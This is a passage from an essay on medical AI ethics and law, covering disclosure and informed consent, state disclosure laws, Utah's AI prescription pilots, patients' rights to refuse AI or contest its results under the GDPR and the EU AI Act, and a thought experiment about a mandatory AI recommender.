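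Only 16% of respondents said a provider had ever used AI in their care, as far as they knew, and 46% weren't sure. The true share is probably higher. According to Healthcare Dive, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024, and 72% of doctors in an American Medical Association survey in early 2026 used AI for at least one purpose. Much of this use was for billing, scheduling and paperwork, so these figures don't show how often AI influenced a diagnosis.

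A court applying *Canterbury* could take the survey as evidence about reasonable patients, but only with care, because Yam and colleagues asked what people thought they should be told, not whether the information would change their decisions. More than half wanted to know if AI booked their appointments, but hardly anyone would refuse a biopsy because AI had scheduled it. The results therefore support a general policy of openness more than the claim that a patient's consent is invalid without disclosure.

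### The case against a general duty

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejects the view that doctors always have an ethical duty to disclose their use of medical AI. Hatherley is not convinced by arguments for the duty based on risk, patients' rights, materiality (whether the information matters to the patient's decision) or autonomy. Hatherley fears that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by giving hospitals and developers a way to avoid responsibility when someone misuses an AI.

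A general duty to tell patients about AI is hard to defend on the basis of risk. An AI may be biased, or a hacker may tamper with it, but a tired radiologist may also miss a tumour, and doctors are not expected to tell patients how tired the radiologist was. If an AI makes a scan's result more reliable overall, it is odd to single it out as a danger. The argument is much stronger when the AI adds a risk that the patient could avoid, for instance because it is less accurate for people like her and a specialist could read the scan instead.

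Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) develop the worry about responsibility in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery. Hospitals may be tempted to justify using a poor AI the same way, by adding a paragraph to the forms patients sign on arrival. Patients rarely read or understand those forms, and often can't get care at that clinic without signing. Even patients who read the forms can't assess or fix an AI's faults.

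Spector-Bagdady and London distinguish AI tools that patients can choose to use from those built into a hospital's care. A patient can decide whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before she books a therapy appointment, so it makes sense to ask for her consent. But neither she nor her doctor can usually opt out of software that warns staff of sepsis. The hospital must make sure that both kinds of tool are safe, effective and fair before anyone uses them. Cohen suggests that the legal duty to disclose may be strongest when a doctor has no good reason to believe the AI is right. Spector-Bagdady and London accept that a reasonable patient would want to know that her doctor lacks such a reason, but they deny that her consent would make it right to use the system.

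*Race in the Machine* argues that people of colour should be told when a technology that probably encodes generations of unequal treatment is managing their health. They do have an interest in knowing. But if an AI that reads lung scans misses more cancers in Black patients, a hospital that only warned them would leave them to choose between a worse test and none. The hospital should repair the AI or have a radiologist read their scans independently.

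The worry about responsibility is a good objection to treating disclosure as a waiver of liability, but not to disclosure itself, because a hospital can tell the bookkeeper about the AI and remain fully liable for the AI's mistakes.

Disclosure may also lead some patients to reject good advice, such as to have a biopsy. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for diagnosis or treatment. But the obstetrician in Montgomery didn't mention a risk for a similar reason, to stop women from choosing what she thought was the worse option, and the court rejected that reasoning. A doctor can instead tell a patient how the AI's record compares with a radiologist's, so that the patient doesn't have to judge it by its reputation.

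### Consent to advice that nobody can explain

If the AI is a black box, the doctor can say that it was involved but can't explain why this spot scored 8% and a similar one scored 3%. The bookkeeper may seem unable to give informed consent if nobody understands the advice.

Yet patients already consent to drugs whose workings are just as mysterious, such as lithium, which is London's example. Scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics make people unconscious, but a patient can validly consent to one because she can learn what it will probably do to her, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper can consent to a biopsy without knowing how the AI works. She needs to know how often spots with a score like hers turn out to be cancer, how often the needle causes a collapsed lung, and what might happen if she waits.

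The comparison between an opaque AI and an anaesthetic has limits. A trial of an anaesthetic tests the same drug that the patient will receive, but developers can update an AI, so a study of last year's version may not apply to the one that read her scan. A doctor can also usually explain why she chose a particular anaesthetic for a patient, even if she can't explain how it works in the brain. She may be unable to explain why an opaque AI made its recommendation, which could rest on a mistake or a value judgement that the patient would reject.

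An AI's recommendation about the bookkeeper's scan can hide a value judgement. Suppose the AI recommends a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%. Out of every 20 people whose chance is exactly 5%, one has cancer and the other 19 would have a biopsy they didn't need. Whoever set the cutoff therefore judged one missed cancer to be as bad as 19 needless biopsies. The bookkeeper might think a missed cancer is only ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, perhaps because she has weak lungs and would have another scan soon. Her own cutoff would then be 1 in 11, or about 9%. If her chance of cancer were 8%, the AI would recommend a biopsy, but by her own values she would do better to wait.

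If the doctor tells her only that the AI recommends a biopsy, she can't discover this. If the doctor gives her the 8%, the risks of each option and some idea of how reliable the estimate is, she can decide for herself, and her consent can be informed even though nobody can explain how the AI reached its score. Her consent can't be informed if the recommendation is all anyone can give her. The doctor should also tell her that the score can't be explained, since some patients would want another opinion for that reason. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, similarly suggest basing the law in this area on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient work through the options together.

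### Disclosure laws

Some American states have passed laws on the question before courts have settled it. Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. This doesn't apply if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message, or if the message concerns only matters such as scheduling and billing.

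Texas passed two broader laws in 2025. Senate Bill 1188 requires health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment. They must do so by the day they first provide the service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

In Texas, the bookkeeper's doctor would have to tell her that AI was used on her scan. California's law wouldn't require this, because the AI marked an image for a radiologist and didn't write to her. It would apply if a chatbot sent her the result without a professional checking the message. Neither state requires the notice to include the AI's accuracy, so a patient in Texas could be told everything the law requires and still not know how much to trust the 8%.

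Since 2024, Utah has required disclosure when people interact with AI in a regulated occupation such as medicine, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Utah is also testing what patients should be told when an AI does part of a doctor's job.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 the company Doctronic launched an AI service in Utah that renews prescriptions. A licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug, and the AI may renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not change the dose. The permitted drugs include atorvastatin, a common statin, but not controlled substances. If the bookkeeper lived in Utah and already took atorvastatin, she could prove her identity online, photograph the bottle and answer the AI's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. If the AI found no problem,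 it would send the renewal to her pharmacy.

The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025, lists what Doctronic must tell her before the AI discusses her request:

- the company's name and contact details
- that she is interacting with generative AI
- exactly how the company will use and share her information
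- that she can complain to the state office, and how

The patient must acknowledge this notice before going on. Under Doctronic's plan, which is part of the agreement, patients will consent to take part and can ask for a doctor's review at any point. The website must make that option clear throughout, and the office states that patients don't have to give a reason. The AI must also refer difficult cases to a doctor, and pharmacists can refer a renewal they have doubts about.

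Doctronic's notice goes further than California's or Texas's, but it doesn't have to include how often doctors disagree with the AI. A reasonable patient might care more about that than about the company's address. Because every renewal carries a doctor's name, she may also assume that a doctor reviewed hers before it was sent, but in later phases the AI can send a renewal to the pharmacy before any doctor has looked at it. Doctronic could prevent this misunderstanding by adding a sentence to the notice.

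The office does publish results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests during the first five months, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. So out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about two renewals that neither doctor was ready to approve. When the AI passed a request to a doctor for clinical reasons, reviewers thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time.

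Those figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent review. About three months after the launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence yet that patients benefit.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the programme's immediate suspension. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state let the programme continue and later set up a joint working group with the board.

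By August 2026 the programme was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Under the original agreement, this phase would have ended after 250 patients. The office now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs, and its own approval, before the AI can renew prescriptions in that group without prior review. Under the original agreement, doctors would also have checked all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The first term ran until October 2026, and the office must decide whether to extend it.

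Utah has gone beyond prescription renewals. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that can issue adults their first prescription for acne creams and gels. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI may then prescribe on its own to 500 more, with a doctor reviewing its decisions daily. The legal scholar Sara Gerke says in the article that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal permission.

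Disclosure also matters more for a first prescription than for a renewal. Someone who renews a statin has normally had a chance to discuss it with the person who first prescribed it. A new acne patient may never have discussed the treatment with anyone, so once doctors stop approving each prescription in advance, the app will have to tell her about the side effects and alternatives.

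## Can a patient refuse AI and ask for a human?

Patients in Utah's prescription programme can ask for a doctor's review at any point and don't have to say why. Most patients have no such promise. If the bookkeeper learns that an AI will help read her lung scan, she might object in four different ways:

- **She refuses the treatment.** She doesn't want the biopsy that the AI recommends.
- **She refuses the AI's part in the advice.** She wants radiologists to read her scan without it.
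- **She refuses the use of her data.** She doesn't want the hospital to send her scan to the company that runs the AI.
- **She refuses a decision that no human has reviewed.** She accepts the AI, but wants a doctor to check its answer before anyone acts on it.

The law treats these four refusals very differently, although all of them could be called "opting out of AI". A competent adult's right to refuse treatment is close to absolute, while the other three refusals have only partial protection.

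### Refusing the treatment

Ms B, a 43-year-old Englishwoman, was paralysed from the neck down after a blood vessel burst in her neck. She couldn't breathe without a ventilator, and she asked her doctors to switch it off. They refused, even after a psychiatrist found her competent. In *Ms B v. An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), Judge Elizabeth Butler-Sloss ruled that the hospital had treated her unlawfully and awarded her a token £100. Ms B moved to a hospital whose doctors were willing to switch off the ventilator, and died there that April.

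Nobody in that case, including Ms B, doubted that she would die without the ventilator. Her right to refuse it didn't depend on flaws in the advice, so the bookkeeper may refuse a biopsy however accurate the AI becomes.

But a patient's right to refuse a treatment doesn't include a right to choose a different one. In 2005 the Court of Appeal ruled against Leslie Burke, who had a degenerative brain disease and feared that doctors would one day stop feeding him by tube. The court said that doctors must keep feeding a competent patient who wants to live, but that autonomy doesn't entitle a patient to insist on a particular treatment. The bookkeeper can therefore refuse the biopsy, but her right to refuse doesn't entitle her to a radiologist who works without the AI.

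In *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023), Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues discussed a similar problem with 31 people in Britain, including pathologists, software developers, lawyers and patients' representatives. Their example was a test in which the patient swallows a sponge on a string to collect cells from her gullet, and an AI helps check them for changes that can lead to cancer. She may refuse to swallow the sponge for any reason. It is less clear whether she may swallow it and then forbid the AI to analyse her cells. English common law gives her no right to decide how the laboratory processes her sample or to demand that a pathologist analyse it.

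### The case for a right to a human diagnosis

In 2020 the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. The hospital could still use equipment that contains AI, but doctors alone would make the diagnosis and the plan. Ploug and Holm reasoned that doctors help patients to form their values and act on them, that AI systems may be biased and their reasoning is hard to inspect, and that patients may have rational worries about how the spread of AI in medicine will affect society.

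The worry about society is the most unusual, because it could justify refusal even if the AI were better for the patient. A retired nurse might accept that an AI would read her scan more accurately, but fear that in 20 years nobody will know how to read one without it. She might then refuse the AI for the same sort of reason that people boycott a company. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) therefore describes the right as protecting the citizen "as a political actor". The right covers only concerns that are rational and satisfy "public reason", which roughly means that people of different faiths and ideologies could recognise them as reasons.

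A reply, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), supports the right but rejects this basis for it. Under Ploug and Holm's test, the hospital might have to accept the nurse's reason but reject that of a patient whose faith teaches that only a person may pass judgement on the body. The reply objects to judging patients' religions or ideologies in this way, and bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead. It would limit the right when a doctor would have to cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, when the cost would be too high, or when other patients would lose adequate care.

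The reply is right that doctors shouldn't examine a patient's beliefs before honouring her refusal. But an appeal to autonomy doesn't explain why she should have a say over AI in particular, when she has none over most of what happens in a laboratory. Ploug and Holm's other two reasons don't fully explain it either. A doctor can use an AI's forecast and still discuss the patient's values with her, and doctors can be biased too. Bias is a stronger reason for patients who have evidence that an AI works poorly for people like them.

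### What is the patient trying to protect?

In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) imagine a patient who tells her doctor not to use a large language model in her care. They don't think autonomy alone can settle whether the doctor must comply. Patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and their health information, but a less established claim over the tools a doctor uses to think. The strength of a patient's objection therefore depends on which interest it protects.

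If the hospital knows what that interest is, it can often protect the interest without a separate service staffed by people. The table applies this approach to the bookkeeper's scan.

| Her concern | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| An outside company will see her scan | Running the AI on the hospital's own computers |
| The AI may work poorly for women like her | Accuracy figures for her group, or a specialist's own reading |
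| Nobody will take responsibility | A named doctor who checks the answer and is accountable for it |
| She opposes the use of AI in medicine | A diagnosis made entirely by people |

Temsah and colleagues also distinguish a negative claim, such as "keep my data out of that system", from a positive claim on the hospital's staff and money, such as "find me a radiologist who will do this without AI". They think the negative claim can be strong, especially when it concerns privacy, but the positive claim is harder to justify.

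That distinction works well while the hospital has staff who can do the job with or without AI. But if it no longer employs people to read scans unaided, a patient who refuses AI is also asking for extra staff, whether or not they mean to.

A patient who refuses AI may also not know what she is refusing. AI may take the notes, search the medical literature, rank patients by urgency and suggest a treatment, all in one visit. Temsah and colleagues recommend that the doctor ask which of these uses bothers her, tell her which ones the clinic can switch off, and explain any consequences, such as a slower review. The doctor should then record what they agreed.

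### Tools, costs and worse care

Patients don't choose their doctor's other tools. The pathologists in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops pointed out that they don't tell patients how they process slides, and asked why AI should be different. This is a good objection to letting patients veto software that finds a research paper for the doctor, but it is weaker when the AI's answer largely settles the diagnosis. Temsah and colleagues, like Rodriguez, compare such a system to a trainee who takes part in an operation, though a patient who declines a trainee may have to wait for a senior surgeon.

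A human alternative also uses staff time that other patients need. In the Swedish screening trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. They would do 20,000 readings without AI and 11,200 with it, so each woman who refuses the AI adds an average of 0.88 readings. If 500 women refused, the radiologists would do 440 more readings, an increase of about 4%. If 5,000 refused, the increase would be 39%.

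The clinic could probably handle a few hundred refusals, but several thousand would make other women wait longer. One workshop participant said, "The NHS is not designed for choice," and thought that focusing on choice could be unethical when the health service has more pressing problems. Others thought it could be unethical to leave people who distrust AI with no alternative.

Refusing AI may also mean worse care. A competent patient may accept that for herself, as Ms B accepted death. But the doctor would have to provide the worse care, which is different from not treating her. Surgeons already face this problem with Jehovah's Witnesses, who may refuse blood transfusions. Some surgeons will operate on them without blood, but a surgeon who thinks this too dangerous may decline. Similarly, a radiologist might agree to read a simple X-ray unaided, while a cancer specialist might refuse to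 plan complex radiotherapy without software.

But refusing AI isn't always a medical mistake. In the earlier example, a patient with the rare blood disorder would get a more reliable diagnosis by asking for the doctor alone. Temsah and colleagues make the same point about people whom developers left out of their data, and say that doctors shouldn't assume a refusal is uninformed.

### Contesting the AI's answer

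A patient who accepts the AI may still want to challenge what it says. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue for a right to contest an AI's diagnosis. They call the bare right "empty", because a patient gains nothing by saying that she disagrees if she doesn't know what the diagnosis was based on. They want her to be able to challenge four things, which the bookkeeper's scan illustrates:

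- **The data.** She could ask what the AI used and where it came from, and discover that her record wrongly lists 20 years of smoking.
- **Bias.** She could ask whose scans the developers used, who labelled them, and how anyone tested the system for bias.
- **Performance.** She could ask how often the AI is wrong, what led to her score, what else the spot might be, and what would make the hospital reconsider.
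- **The division of labour.** She could ask whether the radiologist read the scan before or after seeing the AI's score, and who is legally responsible for the diagnosis.

The hospital wouldn't have to give all this to everyone. Ploug and Holm think most patients won't want to contest anything, so the hospital need only tell each patient that an AI gave advice and provide the rest if she asks.

Contesting an AI's result can work better than refusing the AI. If the hospital corrects the bookkeeper's smoking history, her estimated chance of cancer might fall from 8% to 3%, and she might decide to wait. If she only refused the AI, the false history would stay in her record and could mislead the radiologist too.

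Patients seem to want the right to opt out of AI and the right to dispute or correct its recommendations. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants wanted both, based on 15 focus groups with 87 people in the United States just before the Covid-19 pandemic. One participant had found procedures in their medical record that had never happened. The groups were 93% white, and no participant knew of AI having affected their care, so the study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common those reasons are.

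#### A second opinion, perhaps from another AI

Ploug and Holm (2023) give three reasons why a right to refuse AI may not protect patients well. The right lets a patient avoid a biased or inaccurate system but does nothing to correct the system. A patient who refuses also loses any benefit the AI would have brought. As those benefits grow, more people will give up the right in order to get them.

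They therefore argue for a right to a second opinion, which the health service would have to arrange. They think patients need this right more with AI than with doctors because AI errors are systematic. A doctor who looks at a case again may notice a mistake, but a system that hasn't changed will produce the same result from the same data.

Ploug and Holm think the second opinion could come from another AI, as long as it is independent. Independence affects how many of the first AI's mistakes the second would catch. Suppose the first is wrong about 100 patients in 1,000, and the second is equally accurate. If their errors are independent, the second will disagree with the first about 90 of those 100 patients. If both were trained on similar records and make mostly the same mistakes, it might disagree about only 20. But the independent system would also wrongly disagree about 90 patients whom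 the first got right, so someone would have to resolve 180 disagreements.

Another AI doesn't help the retired nurse, who objects to AI as such. Ploug and Holm haven't dropped the right to refuse, though. In slides for a talk in Basel, Holm (2024) still listed a right to "human only" care alongside contestation and a second opinion. Their 2023 paper adds a right to choose a decision by AI alone if it is likely to give a better outcome than one with human involvement.

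### An opt-out needs an alternative

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, says that a right to refuse AI is meaningful only when there is "a clinically reasonable alternative". Suppose the bookkeeper can have an AI-supported reading tomorrow or a human one in eight months. She can refuse the AI, but a cancer could spread while she waits. If the human reading carried a large fee, only people who could pay it would have a choice.

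Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, found the same worry in a small British survey. Patients and health professionals were the largest groups among the 42 respondents. Many thought that competent patients should be able to reject AI, even when that is unwise. But one asked, "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" Another wondered whether patients could still refuse if AI became the "gold standard" for reading scans and people lost the skill or were no longer available.

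A right to opt out could become useless without anyone abolishing it. At first the AI assists radiologists who can work without it, so they can easily honour a refusal. As the AI improves, the hospital hires fewer radiologists, and those who remain get less practice. Eventually an unaided reading may fall below the standard of care, and a doctor who provides one risks a lawsuit. The patient can still refuse the AI, but she would then have to go without the scan.

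Temsah and colleagues say that patients who refuse AI shouldn't be denied appropriate care or given less of it, but also that a hospital needn't maintain a complete parallel service. A hospital can follow both recommendations only while its doctors can still work without the AI.

A health service that wanted to keep the choice open could pay for a few regional centres where doctors diagnose patients without AI. That would be cheaper than doing so in every hospital, and it would keep some doctors practised at diagnosis in case the AI failed. The centres could also supply some of the independent diagnoses that Froomkin and colleagues want for checking AI. But people who refuse AI may differ from other patients in age, health or background, so researchers couldn't simply compare the two groups' results.

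Some patients can't make this choice at all. Yu points out that discussing AI in an emergency could delay urgent treatment. An unconscious patient can't refuse, and her relatives may disagree about whether she would want to.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The closest thing to a legal right to a human is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) argues that many automated medical decisions would be significant enough.

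The rule has exceptions. In general, an organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data. The patient must have explicitly consented, or the processing must be necessary for a substantial public interest recognised in law, and there must be safeguards in either case.

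If the hospital relies on consent, the patient can refuse. If she consents, she can still give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. If the hospital relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't explicitly require human intervention to be one of them.

Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". Van Kolfschooten describes systems that sort images by themselves and show a health professional only the borderline ones. If such a system told a man that his mole was harmless, nobody would have looked at the picture, and Article 22 would probably apply. It probably wouldn't apply to the bookkeeper's scan, because a radiologist checked the spot. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires someone with the competence and authority to change the decision.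 A radiologist who approved every answer after a two-second glance might not meet that standard.

The EU's Court of Justice read the rule broadly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency produced credit scores, and banks used them to decide whether to lend. The court held that the score could itself be an automated decision, because a poor one led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. By the same reasoning, a cancer score that doctors nearly always followed might fall under Article 22, even if a doctor signed the diagnosis. The red alerts in the Kenyan trial would not fall under it, since officers seldom followed them in full. Article 22 could therefore cover more of medicine as AI improves and doctors override it less often.

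Even then, as van Kolfschooten explains, the patient gets a person who can confirm or change the AI's decision after the AI has made it, rather than a person who decides instead of the AI. This review may come too late if an insulin pump has already delivered the dose. The reviewer may also trust the AI too much to change its decision.

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU. Parliament loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but left stricter limits in place for decisions that use health data. The United States has no general equivalent, though some states protect patients from particular automated decisions. In California, for example, a health insurer may not rely on AI alone to deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision.

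#### Refusing the use of data

Under the GDPR, consent is only one of the legal grounds for using patient data, so a hospital can usually process the bookkeeper's record to treat her without asking for separate consent. She has more say over other uses. In England, the national data opt-out lets patients stop the health service from using their confidential information for research and planning, with some exceptions. The opt-out doesn't affect data used for their own care. From March 2029, people in the EU will generally be able to opt out of the reuse of their electronic health data for purposes such as research and training AI.

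### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act mostly places duties on the companies that make AI and the organisations that use it, and gives patients few rights. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI used in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by disregarding or reversing an answer and by stopping the system. A hospital that uses one must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. This should make it easier for the bookkeeper's radiologist to overrule the AI, but it doesn't entitle the bookkeeper to have a radiologist review her scan.

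The Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions, including those made with AI that prices health insurance, but van Kolfschooten notes that this right excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. The bookkeeper might therefore be able to demand an explanation of her premium but not of her 8% chance of cancer. The GDPR partly fills this gap when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the organisation used her data to reach it.

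Most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The table shows the current dates that matter most to patients, taken from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities |
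| 2 August 2026 | Most general rules, including that chatbots must make clear they are AI unless this is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients and pricing health insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the postponement only bought time. Ploug, by contrast, worries that the Act does too little for individuals. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports a commentary led by Ploug that calls for patients' rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion. A proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights, which isn't law, would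 include rights to refuse automated medical decisions and to have meaningful human contact, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*.

### What can a patient demand?

The table shows what the bookkeeper could insist on if she were having her scan in Europe today.

| Her request | Can she insist on it? |
|---|---|
| No biopsy | Yes, if she is competent |
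| Correction of a false smoking history | Yes, in the EU and Britain |
| No use of her scan to train future AI | Sometimes, depending on the country and the legal basis |
| No AI in the reading of her scan | Usually not, though she can refuse the scan or look for another clinic |
| A person's review of a fully automated decision | In the EU, yes if the decision rests on her consent; otherwise it depends on the law that permits it |
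| A second opinion from a doctor | It depends on her health service or insurer |

She can ask for any of these things even where she can't insist, and it helps to ask before the scan. The hospital can still keep her images from an outside company then, and have a radiologist read them without AI. Afterwards, the company may already have her data, and a radiologist who has seen the AI's score can't forget it. She would then need another radiologist who hasn't seen the score to read the scan.

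## Could a mandatory AI recommender with no way out be justified?

A patient who refuses AI may end up less healthy than she would have been with it, so someone who cared only about health might want to abolish opt-outs. Suppose a country enrols every adult in a single AI recommender, which reads their medical records and tells them which tests, treatments and habits to choose. Nobody can leave, and anyone who doesn't follow its recommendations pays a fine that few people can afford. On average, people are healthier than they were under ordinary care.

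This scheme is imaginary, but it is a good test of what better outcomes can justify. It is both mandatory and non-revocable, and the table separates these two features by showing four ways an AI could manage the bookkeeper's heart medicines.

| | She can leave | She can't leave |
|---|---|---|
| **She chooses to join** | She signs up for an AI programme that adjusts her medicines, and can cancel it any day | She signs a contract that lets the AI choose her medicines for the rest of her life |
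| **She has to join** | Her insurer enrols her and cuts her cover if she doesn't take the tablets, but she can go back to ordinary care | The national scheme enrols her, fines her if she doesn't take the tablets, and never lets her go |

Even if a country can justify making people join the scheme, it needs a separate reason to stop them from leaving. If the AI really does improve their health, the country could enrol them, let them see the results and allow anyone who is dissatisfied to leave. A defender of the mandatory scheme has to explain what would go wrong if people could do that.

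### The case for closing the exit

People might use an exit at the wrong moment. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to protect her heart, but she cancels the programme in a bad week of aching legs. She means to rejoin in the new year and never does. If many people are like her, a programme they can quit will mostly protect those who would have taken their tablets anyway. Conly's case for compulsory health measures rests on failures of this kind, which an exit would allow.

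Some benefits also depend on everyone taking part. In a 1972 essay, Gerald Dworkin considers a law that stops employees from working more than 40 hours a week. Every worker might want shorter hours, but each could gain by working longer while the others stopped at 40, so a voluntary agreement would fail. Dworkin quotes Mill's view that such a law gives effect to people's judgement of their own interests rather than overruling it.

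Antibiotics raise the same problem, because bacteria become resistant when too many people take the drugs. Suppose, with invented figures, that doing without antibiotics for minor infections gives each person one extra day of illness over her life. If everyone did without them, each person would also avoid ten days of illness from resistant bacteria, and so would be ill for nine fewer days overall. But each person could avoid one more day of illness by being the only exception. An AI that decided who needed antibiotics, and allowed no exceptions, could secure the nine-day gain for everyone.

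This argument isn't paternalistic, and it explains why people shouldn't be free to leave. But it covers only advice whose benefits depend on what other people do. The bookkeeper's statin protects only her own heart. Her medical records might help the AI advise other patients, but it could learn from those records even if she didn't take the tablets.

A defender can also argue that letting people leave the scheme would lead to more deaths. Suppose the scheme prevents 2,000 deaths a year, and 10% of people would leave if they could. If those people are at average risk, letting them leave would result in 200 more deaths a year. Many of those who died would never have thought carefully about leaving, and it would be hard to tell their families that the option was worth it. This is the strongest argument for the scheme, but it assumes that the AI will keep saving lives for as long as people have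 to follow it.

Finally, a defender may say that people would agree to the scheme. Someone who didn't know whether she would turn out to be disciplined or weak-willed might accept a rule that protected her either way. But the fact that someone would agree to a rule doesn't mean she has agreed to it. Perhaps most people in Mary Schloendorff's position would have agreed to the operation, but by her account she had told the staff not to operate.

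A parliament that voted for the scheme would have some authority to introduce it. But voters can normally repeal a law. If they could repeal this one, the scheme would have a way out, though people could only use it together. If they couldn't, the scheme would resemble what political philosophers call a pact of subjection, in which a people permanently hands its power to a ruler. Ellerman (2024) compares such pacts to voluntary slavery and argues that consent is necessary to make an institution legitimate but isn't sufficient. On this view, some rights are inalienable, meaning that people can't give them up even by choice.

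### Can people bind their later selves?

Even if every adult freely signed up for life, the scheme would still have to keep people enrolled after they changed their minds.

Mill discusses a man who sells himself into slavery. The law in most countries treated such a contract as void, and Mill agreed. He argues that other people should normally leave a man to make his own choices, partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that he finds the result at least bearable. A man who stays in a job he could leave gives new evidence of this every day, but a man who sells himself gives it only once, because he can't leave afterwards. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that a man "should be free not to be free".

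For the same reason, the bookkeeper's staying in a scheme with no exit would be no evidence that it suits her.

Unlike a slave, however, the bookkeeper would give up control over only her health decisions, not her whole life. Mill accepts that people constantly have to agree to some limits on their freedom, but he doubts that any contract, except one about money, should leave a person no liberty to back out. The German thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt held that agreements involving personal services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time. Mill largely agrees about the law, but adds that someone who leaves may have moral obligations to people who relied on her. If other patients depended on the bookkeeper's participation, she might owe them some notice before leaving, but she would hardly owe them participation for life.

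In another work, which Dworkin quotes, Mill gives a more direct reason. He thinks people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but makes an exception for someone who decides "irrevocably now" what will be best for her in the distant future. She hasn't experienced the result yet, and can't change course if it is bad. The bookkeeper will know how a statin makes her feel after taking it for a month, but nobody knows what it is like to live under an AI recommender for 20 years.

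Robert Nozick thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, since refusing to enforce such a contract also limits what they can do with their lives.

Feinberg can't easily dismiss that view, because he prefers to read Mill as saying that a person is sovereign over her own life, much as a country is over its territory, and has a right to make even ruinous choices. That right seems to include giving her sovereignty away. Feinberg argues that the state may still refuse to enforce any contract that does this. A choice this harmful and permanent would have to be fully voluntary, and courts could hardly ever be sure that it was, so refusing to enforce all such contracts is the safest rule.

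Courts have a good reason not to enforce a lifelong contract with an AI recommender. They would have to establish that each person had understood what she was agreeing to, but even the AI's developers can't know what it will recommend in 20 years.

In the slavery case, Dworkin thinks the state may void the contract to preserve the man's freedom to make future choices. He concludes that paternalism is justified only if it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned, and he accepts seat belt and motorcycle helmet laws on the same principle. A defender of the recommender could use this principle to argue that a stroke would take away far more of the bookkeeper's choices than the scheme does.

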